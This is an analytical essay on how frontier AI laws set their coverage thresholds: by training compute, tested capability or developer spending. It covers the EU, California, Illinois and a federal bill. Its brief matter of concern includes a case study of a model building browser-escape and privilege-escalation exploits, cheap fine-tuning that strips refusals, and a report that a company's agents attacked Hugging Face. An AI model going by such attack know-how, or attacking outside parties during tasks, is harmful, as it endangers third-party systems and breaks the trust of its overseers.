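The second model is just over the American threshold. If it had been trained on 33 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^25, and the American laws would not have applied. The approximation can be off by more than 2%, partly because it leaves out some of the computation used to relate the words of a long text to each other. The choice of method could therefore decide whether the laws apply to a model this close to the threshold.

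Heim and Koessler don't think these details are critical, because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. A leading company just under the threshold this year will be far over it next year. But a smaller company that trains one model of about this size and then stops has a reason to stay under the threshold by leaving out the last trillion tokens.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in *pre-training*, the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data. They give three reasons. The research behind scaling laws relates performance to pre-training compute. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for particular uses, added little to the total in the cases they knew of, usually about 1% and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model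 repeatedly, so they would have to keep recalculating the total.

The second reason is weaker than it was. Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the approaches that work. Counting only pre-training compute could now miss a substantial part of the total. The Illinois act and the federal bill both explicitly include reinforcement learning.

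Some work is still hard to classify. Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, which guides how to interpret the law, the total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. The Illinois act and the federal bill don't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^25 operations having an older model write practice problems, then 8 × 10^25 training a new model on them. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if the practice problems count, and 8 × 10^25 if they don't.

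### Why Europe chose 10^25 and America 10^26

The two thresholds serve different purposes. European lawmakers wanted to cover the most advanced models that already existed, and the AI Act places a model in its systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this is hard to judge directly, the act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler report that by July 2024, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed this threshold, and outside estimates put several others above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

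A threshold this low was bound to cover some models that posed little risk, so the act lets providers contest the presumption that their models pose systemic risk. A provider must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model has met or will meet the threshold. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, after considering criteria such as its number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

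The American number came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order was aimed at the next generation of models, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported one that large. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have all used its number. Developers have since begun training models above the threshold, so it is now at or below the frontier rather than above it.

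The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The state laws have no equivalent. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold makes sense. Specialised biology tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many more organisations. Data quality also matters much more to what these tools can do, which makes compute a weaker guide to their risk.

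The legal form of the American threshold makes it easier to apply, but officials can't add a dangerous model that falls below it. Heim and Koessler suggest that, other things being equal, stricter duties should go with a higher threshold. Europe and America have done the reverse, since Europe imposes heavier duties at a tenth of the compute. The right to rebut the European presumption partly offsets this, but a provider has to gather the evidence and persuade the Commission.

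### Whether fine-tuning someone else's model counts

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A start-up downloads them and uses another 10^22 operations to train the model to answer questions about tax law. It is unclear whether this makes the start-up a frontier developer.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the compute total is cumulative, so a developer must add up the stages of its own work. The Illinois General Assembly's act refers to changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which doesn't settle whether a developer must also count compute used by another developer.

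On a broad reading, California's SB 53 covers a start-up that fine-tunes a model another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The threshold applies to the model, so the original training counts along with the start-up's own, and the definition doesn't require the same company to have done both. Because fine-tuning is a kind of training, the start-up has trained a frontier model. *California's SB 53*, a law-firm article by Glassman, goes further and describes the act as aimed at large companies that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model, although the definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention deployment.

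On a narrow reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer because it used only one ten-thousandth of the required computing power itself. To be a frontier developer in Illinois, a company must have trained its model, or begun to, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for frontier models. If any training of a frontier model were enough, those words would be redundant, because a frontier model is over the threshold by definition. Courts generally try to avoid readings that make words in a statute redundant.

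The narrow reading is probably better. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and the broad reading would make every such customer a frontier developer. This would be a strange result for a law that, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), focuses mainly on well-resourced companies at the frontier. The federal bill also lists "enabling a new fine-tuning capability" among the changes to a model that may call for a new risk assessment, which suggests its drafters expected the original developer to deal with the risks of letting others fine-tune.

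But on the narrow reading, a model can exceed the threshold without any company that trained it being a frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 6 × 10^24, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26. The broad reading would make the second company a frontier developer, even though it did only 6% of the work. Companies probably couldn't avoid the Illinois act by deliberately splitting the training between them, because the act defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

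The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, said that the original developer would not count as the frontier developer of a version made by an unaffiliated person. The person who made the new version would count if they met "the requirements of this definition" for that version. This language, which isn't in the act as passed, would have protected the original developer from responsibility for other people's versions. It would not have settled the start-up's position, because those requirements are in dispute.

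The broad reading would matter little to the start-up, which would have only the lighter duties and wouldn't be subject to the penalty clauses in California and Illinois. It would matter much more to a bank with $20 billion in revenue that fine-tunes the same model for its staff. Under it, the bank would be a *large* frontier developer, so it would need a safety plan and, from 2028, an Illinois audit. The federal bill's spending test might exempt the bank from those duties.

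The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a numerical rule for this problem. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The start-up would have to use more than 10^26 operations to become a provider. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out how much compute went into it, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 threshold instead.

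This rule is clearer than the American wording, but a small amount of compute can change a model a great deal. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals at very little cost. Neither the European rule nor the narrow American reading would cover a start-up that did this to a model with dangerous knowledge of biology.

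### Who can change the number

Any fixed threshold will go out of date, and there are good reasons to move it in either direction. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so a regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering equally capable models. But better methods and cheaper chips also bring more small companies above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. A regulator might also raise it after learning that models of a certain size are safe, or after society has improved its defences against the harm they could do. Heim and Koessler conclude that the right direction isn't obvious in advance.

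Regulators could account for better training methods by counting *effective compute*, the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. They also describe a threshold that moves automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If the largest run used 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26. This would keep the law focused on the leading companies, but it could stop covering a developer because a competitor had trained a larger model, even though the developer's own model was as dangerous as before.

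Legislatures have instead fixed a number and set up procedures for reviewing it.

| | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Advice due by January 1, 2027, then every year |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, with advice from the state's emergency management agency | Up or down | Reports due by January 1, 2029, then every year |
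| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | When necessary to reflect the state of the art |

California reviews its definition of a frontier model every year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Under the statute, as reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, the department is to aim for simple tests that companies can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler claim these three advantages, among others, for compute, so the department has reason to keep a compute test even if it recommends a different threshold.

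The department can only advise, however. An amended version of SB 1047 would have required a new state agency to update the definition by regulation every year, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that agencies can generally change rules faster than legislatures can. However, in comments on a California working group's draft report, LawAI identified three obstacles to effective updating: companies find it hard to plan around unpredictable changes, people fear that agencies will overreach, and state agencies may lack the necessary expertise. It recommended regular reviews and fixed procedures.

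In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, although the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block the change. Under the AI Act, it must consider improvements in algorithms and hardware efficiency. Heim and Koessler think the inclusion of hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper computing lets more companies afford to train a model of a given size but doesn't make that model any more dangerous.

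The federal bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending, but not lower them. An increase could not take effect until at least 180 days after the final rule came out. The ban on lowering thresholds addresses the fear of overreach, since a company below them would know that only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

The rule can conflict with the bill's criterion for setting the thresholds. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose better training methods allow a developer in 2029 to use 2.5 × 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as one that took 10^26 in 2026. If the 2026 model presented a catastrophic risk, the 2029 model probably would too, and the threshold should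 be lower under the bill's criterion. The Under Secretary could publish that conclusion but would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

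## The case for a threshold on what a model can do

Lawmakers who write frontier AI laws want to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar losses. Training compute matters to them only because models trained with more of it tend to be capable of more harm. Supporters of capability thresholds would instead decide whether a law applies based directly on what the model can do.

Suppose a security company with forty employees trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly on source code and reports of past break-ins, and the model can take over a hospital's network without human help. A media company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, mostly on speech and video, and testers find that it can barely write a working program. The American laws cover only the media company's model. A threshold based on the ability to attack protected networks unaided would instead cover only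 the security company's model.

A capability threshold also doesn't need to be lowered when developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with less compute. Tests can detect improvements that developers make after pre-training, which add little to a count of training operations. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that serious risks don't necessarily require large training runs, especially as more people can afford to fine-tune models with published weights.

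### Between compute and risk

If a threshold should track closeness to harm, a law could go further and base it on risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) conclude in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to be the only basis for such decisions.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

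To apply such a limit, someone has to estimate the risk. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a pathogen that would kill 10,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of success. A new model would raise that chance to 3%. The expected number of extra deaths is:

20 × (0.03 − 0.01) × 10,000 = 4,000 a year

If only two groups are trying, the answer is 400. The developer can study the change from 1% to 3%, at least roughly, by giving volunteers related tasks with and without the model, but it can't find out how many groups are trying. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. There have also been too few incidents to provide much data, and the risk of rare disasters is hard to estimate in any field.

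Even with good estimates of risk, people would disagree about how much to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged across industries and countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Capability is the part of risk that a developer can test, but it is an imperfect proxy because harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues still consider test results much less uncertain than risk estimates. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute only as a first filter and capability to decide when a developer must add safeguards. They would use risk estimates to help set the capability threshold.

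To set the threshold this way, a regulator starts with the amount of harm it would accept and works back to what the model may be able to do. If it would accept 100 extra deaths a year and 20 groups are trying, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. With two groups, the limit is 0.5 points. The regulator then has to work out which test results correspond to that increase. Because the inputs are poor, Koessler and colleagues want the answer to inform the threshold without determining it.

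The exercise is still useful because it puts different dangers on one scale. Without it, a company could tolerate ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from pathogens without noticing. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. A company that ignores likelihood may restrict a model that few criminals could or would misuse.

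### How high to set the threshold

Raman and colleagues, writing for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin before the risk becomes severe. They would set the limit at roughly a "substantial" increase in risk, which they define as more than detectable. They say Anthropic set its threshold for weapons capabilities at human expert level. They suggest one well below that, such as halfway there, especially for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights.

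Raman and colleagues also discuss how to treat statistical uncertainty. Suppose a plan sets the threshold at a 10-point increase in novices' success rate, and a trial finds an increase of 8 points with a confidence interval from 2 to 14. The model is below the threshold if the developer uses only the average, but above it under a more cautious rule that uses the upper end of the interval. They would have the developer run a larger trial to narrow the interval.

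If a developer compares each new model with the best one already available, every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing. For example, five successive models that each add 4 points would all stay under a 5-point limit but together add 20. Raman and colleagues therefore warn against using existing models as the only baseline, and many of the studies they discuss compare the model with an internet search instead.

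They would also ignore a model's safeguards when applying some thresholds, because users can often get around trained refusals or remove them by fine-tuning. A developer therefore couldn't avoid those thresholds by training a dangerous model to refuse harmful requests.

This caution would restrict some harmless models. Raman and colleagues accept this and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. But they don't think capability thresholds suit every harm. A strict threshold works best for weapons, where researchers can measure how much a model helps. The harm from misinformation depends more on how people deploy a model, so testing the model alone reveals less.

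### Capability thresholds in company safety plans

Companies were using capability thresholds before legislatures began discussing them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues counted three that had by then published policies based on capability: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

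Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 tied specific safety measures to specific capabilities, so that a more dangerous model required stronger protection. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2024 started with the ways a model might cause severe harm and identified the capabilities it would need to do so. It called these "critical capability levels", which are different from OpenAI's Critical level.

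OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* explains that the first version had four levels of danger in each area, but the second has only High and Critical. It argues that the two lower levels were useful for comparing models, even though they triggered little action.

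OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with the law, states that it depends on legal compute thresholds and that the *Preparedness Framework* does not. The company therefore uses compute to work out which legal duties apply and capability to decide how to handle a model.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

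- it can find and develop working *zero-day exploits* of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

OpenAI began tightening its controls before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. It concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule that level out, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and set up automatic monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky activity.

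Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this version than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

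Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

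OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release, and OpenAI judged that these were in place. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. In a set of tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also used programs to screen requests and monitor Astra's actions.

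Those protections also affect legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, for a reason other than the threshold. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in an incident that did not involve Astra.

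The main attraction of capability thresholds, as this case shows, is that they rely on tests that can identify specific dangers. OpenAI could have learned from a count of operations that Astra was large, but not that it could break into browsers. Tests revealed that danger, and most of the new safeguards addressed it.

However, OpenAI wrote the definition and decided both that Astra met it and that the safeguards were good enough. The definition also leaves a lot to judgement because it requires exploits in "many" critical systems. The expert work OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system, so a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that two was not many. OpenAI may also change the definition, since it was already rewriting the whole framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

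### Four ways to put capability into law

A statute based on capability has to specify who runs the tests and when. It also has to deal with a developer that never tests its model and so never learns that the law covers it.

| Legal construction | Who tests | When | What happens to a developer that does not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of capabilities in the statute | The developer, unless the statute names someone else | Before release | It breaks the law only if the model has a listed capability and the developer ignored the duties that follow |
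| Designation by an official, EU version | The European Commission, using its own evaluations and other evidence | At any time once it has enough evidence | The Commission can still designate the model, and can fine a provider that refuses access |
| Designation by an official, US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | During development, if the developer agrees | Nothing |
| Compute filter, then capability tests | The developer, an outside evaluator or an agency | At dates the law sets, once the model passes the filter | It breaks the law by not testing |
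| Self-classification | The developer | When the developer chooses, unless the law sets a date | It avoids the extra duties, unless the law treats untested models as dangerous |

The legislature could list dangerous capabilities in the statute. It could say, for example, that a developer has special duties if its model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The law's purpose would be clear, and a small company with a dangerous model would not be exempt. But "substantial help" is vague. Raman and colleagues say a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer. A legislature could achieve that by naming a test and a cutoff score, but developers could then train their models for that test, and the test would soon be out of date. A list also omits dangers that nobody has thought of, whereas a compute threshold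 covers a large model whatever it turns out to be good at.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes shared safety standards. These would require companies to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed successive capability thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base the thresholds on a more general measure, *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

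Like compute, perplexity is a single number that covers every subject, and nobody has to list the dangers in advance. But it doesn't measure whether a model can help make a weapon. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models aren't making the same predictions. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

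Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a bill drafted by Anthropic with something closer to a risk threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster on the scale set in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing. The draft defines severity in numbers but likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "imminent", so the evaluators would have to decide how probable a disaster must be to qualify.

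A law can also let officials designate individual models. The European Commission, for example, can add models to the systemic-risk class using criteria that include the results of capability tests, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model. This arrangement can deal with an unexpectedly capable model without new legislation, but only once somebody notices it. A small developer's model might be on the market for months before officials hear of it.

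President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, creates an American form of designation, but only for cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination in consultation with other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the NSA is an intelligence agency and that the order could have given the job to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

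A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval.

Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. The NSA also knows more about real attackers than a company does, which helps with the missing half of the risk calculation. But secrecy would be a problem in a mandatory law, because a developer facing fines would want to know in advance which results brought its model under the law, and a court would probably want to know too. The order avoids this problem because it imposes no penalties.

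Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter, then testing the models that it selects. This solves the problem of developers avoiding tests, because the duty to test depends on the amount of training compute, which developers know before training starts.

The American state laws already use a compute filter but leave the capability thresholds to the developer. On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further. His outline includes independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

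The weakness is that a small dangerous model is never tested. The forty-person security company would still have no duties if the filter stayed at 10^26 operations. Lowering the filter to 10^25 would cover the company, but also many others whose models are harmless.

**Self-classification.** The law could let each developer decide whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra. Developers know their models best and can test them early. But a developer that expects crossing the threshold to be expensive has a reason to test less thoroughly. It could give its testers two days instead of two months, then truthfully report that they found no evidence the model had crossed the threshold.

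A legislature could reduce that incentive by treating a model as dangerous until its developer had tested it properly. An inspector could then check the test records. This would work only if the tests could detect the capability, and their reliability is a serious question for all four constructions.

### Whether small developers must pay to learn that they are exempt

A developer can calculate its training compute at almost no cost, but under a capability threshold it may have to hire biologists and security specialists to find out whether the law applies. A start-up with a harmless model might spend a large part of its budget proving that it is exempt, which would defeat the purpose of exempting harmless models.

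The best answer is to test in stages. Raman and colleagues cite a recommendation to start with *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions that a developer can run quickly and cheaply. Only models whose scores suggest dangerous knowledge would then undergo *red-teaming*, in which experts spend much longer trying to get harmful help from the model.

Suppose 1,000 developers each have to run a $2,000 benchmark, and the 30 with worrying scores each have to pay $200,000 for red-teaming. The total bill is $8 million, and the other 970 developers pay only $2,000 each. If all 1,000 had to pay for red-teaming, it would cost $200 million.

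The saving depends on where the law sets the pass mark for the benchmark. Raman and colleagues warn that benchmarks are less accurate than red-teaming, so a lenient pass mark would let some dangerous models through. With a stricter mark, perhaps 100 developers would have to pay for red-teaming, though most of their models would turn out not to be dangerous, and the total cost would rise to $22 million.

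The law could also exempt models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations from testing. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a training run of that size would cost about $700,000 in computing, and a developer that can afford that can probably afford a $2,000 benchmark. This exemption would bring back a compute threshold, but at a hundredth of the American one, so it would leave out far fewer dangerous models. Alternatively, the government could run the tests at public expense.

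Most small companies fine-tune existing models, and the law could let them rely on the original developer's test results unless they changed something relevant to those tests. A company that taught a model tax law would not need new tests, but one that trained it on virology papers or removed its refusals would, however little compute it used.

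## The case for a threshold on the developer's size and spending

The compute and capability tests identify a model, and the law then covers whoever trained it, while other proposals start with the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the best-known case for starting with the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They think a frontier AI law should cover the few companies doing the most advanced work, which they estimate at five to ten in the United States, and should identify them by company characteristics such as spending on AI research.

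### Dangers that no single model contains

A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method from a developer and use it to build a powerful model, even if all the developer's released models were harmless. A rule about the properties of models would not address this danger, which comes from how the developer guards its secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the cases of an unvetted employee who sabotages a developer's safety systems and a developer that quietly abolishes the internal body meant to prevent such things.

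Other dangers come from combining models. In one of their examples, a developer owns a very capable autonomous agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains some. Each might be tolerable alone, but the developer could connect them. Hundreds of small models working in parallel pose a similar problem, since a regulator who counted the computing operations used to train each one would learn little about what the group could do.

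Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial institutions according to their size and type. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. The comparison with banks works well for a model that a developer runs on its own servers, where it keeps changing the safeguards and attackers keep looking for ways around them. It works less well for published weights, which the developer no longer controls after release.

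Company-based rules would also avoid some arguments about definitions. A law that requires a report on every new model has to specify when a modified model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that companies report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything they are training, storing or running, and report big decisions as they come up. The states already require quarterly summaries of internal-use risks that work roughly like this, but the transparency reports still depend on deciding which models count as new.

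They are also wary of regulating the uses of AI instead. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users would also have difficulty noticing if a model had learned during training to deceive people.

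### Whether spending is harder to engineer around

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no revenue test. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates than one based on compute, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology does. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding, almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but a spending test would have covered its developer.

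A high enough threshold also excludes small firms by definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan count this as a benefit for the regulator as well as for start-ups, because governments have too few people who understand frontier AI to spread across hundreds of companies.

The obvious way to evade a spending test is to split the research among several subsidiaries that each stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Banking regulators, for instance, look at whether companies are under common control. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden reorganisation would also be easy to spot.

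Their reply doesn't address how a single company classifies its own costs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can hide much of their development work if the rules count only the final training run, and not repeated or discarded work. Suppose a company buys $1.2 billion of chips and uses them 40% of the time for training and 60% for serving customers. The company exceeds a $1 billion threshold if the law counts the whole purchase, but falls below it, at $480 million, if the law counts only the training share.

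The FRONTIER Act defines AI spending as money paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether accountants book a cost at once or spread it over several years. But the Act has no rule for dividing a shared cost, so a developer close to the threshold could dispute whether it was covered, as it could under a compute threshold. The better defence of a spending test is that the companies it is mainly meant for are far above the threshold. A company that spends $20 billion would be covered however its shared costs were divided.

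A more serious weakness is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend little. The forty-person security company whose model can break into hospital networks would escape any threshold based on size or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem. They argue that if this happened, the largest developers would still need special rules, and society would have to invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure.

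### What the California reports say

By contrast, Governor Newsom's working group considered general thresholds on developer size undesirable in the present AI landscape (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). The group found compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but thought compute worked best in combination with other measures.

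SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss similar hybrids, including a law that covers a company if it has both trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent a set amount. They suggest that a hybrid could be a sensible step towards a test based fully on the company. All three state laws and the federal bill are hybrids of this kind, although the state laws use revenue rather than spending.

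The question is still open in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also says that California will have to respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. That would happen largely inside companies, possibly before any release, which is a reason to base the threshold on the developer. Ball was one of the report's advisers and now works at OpenAI.

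### The two tests in use

The states' heaviest duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year, and the $500 million threshold was negotiated. In July 2025 a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, and the committee's later analysis lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Neither document bases the number on an estimate of risk.

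Other legislators have still copied it. Utah's HB 286 combined the 10^26 threshold with a $500 million revenue test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate after the White House told the majority leader it was categorically opposed to the bill.

The FRONTIER Act classifies frontier developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. A developer is large if, with its affiliates, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in that period. It is very large if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Because the revenue thresholds are three-year totals, the lower one averages less than $17 million a year. These are the tests in the bill as introduced. Representative Trahan published an outline of her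 rewrite on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unreleased.

Consider four developers that have each trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. The AI spending figures cover the past 36 months:

- **A laboratory with no revenue.** It has spent $3 billion of its investors' money and sells nothing.
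- **A start-up.** It earns $200 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion.
- **A subsidiary of a technology group.** It has spent $2 billion and has no outside customers. The whole group earns $90 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI.
- **A company with $60 billion in yearly revenue.** It might be a telecommunications firm, and its AI spending could be almost anything.

| Developer | Class and duties in the states | Class and duties under the FRONTIER Act |
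|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue, $3 billion spent | Not large: basic transparency reports and incident reports | Not large: transparency reports and incident reports |
| Start-up with $200 million a year, $1.5 billion spent | Not large: basic transparency reports and incident reports | Large: also a safety plan, yearly compliance audit, internal-use summaries and registration |
| Subsidiary of a technology group | Large: also a safety plan, internal-use summaries and, in Illinois, a yearly audit | Very large: all the duties of a large developer, plus an IVO's adequacy assessment |
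| Company with $60 billion a year | Large: same as the subsidiary | Depends on AI spending: not large below $1 billion, large from $1 billion, very large from $10 billion |

Under the federal bill's registration requirement, a large developer could not develop, release or operate a frontier model without having a current disclosure statement on file and paying a fee. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The penalty for operating without a statement would be $10,000 a day.

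The start-up passes the federal revenue test easily, with $600 million over three years if its sales were steady.

The subsidiary is in the heaviest class only because both tests include its affiliates. By itself, it would look just like the laboratory with no revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns the subsidiary's shares directly. A court would probably include the parent anyway, because otherwise the definition would exclude the most common kind of corporate group, but the sponsors could fix the definition with a few words.

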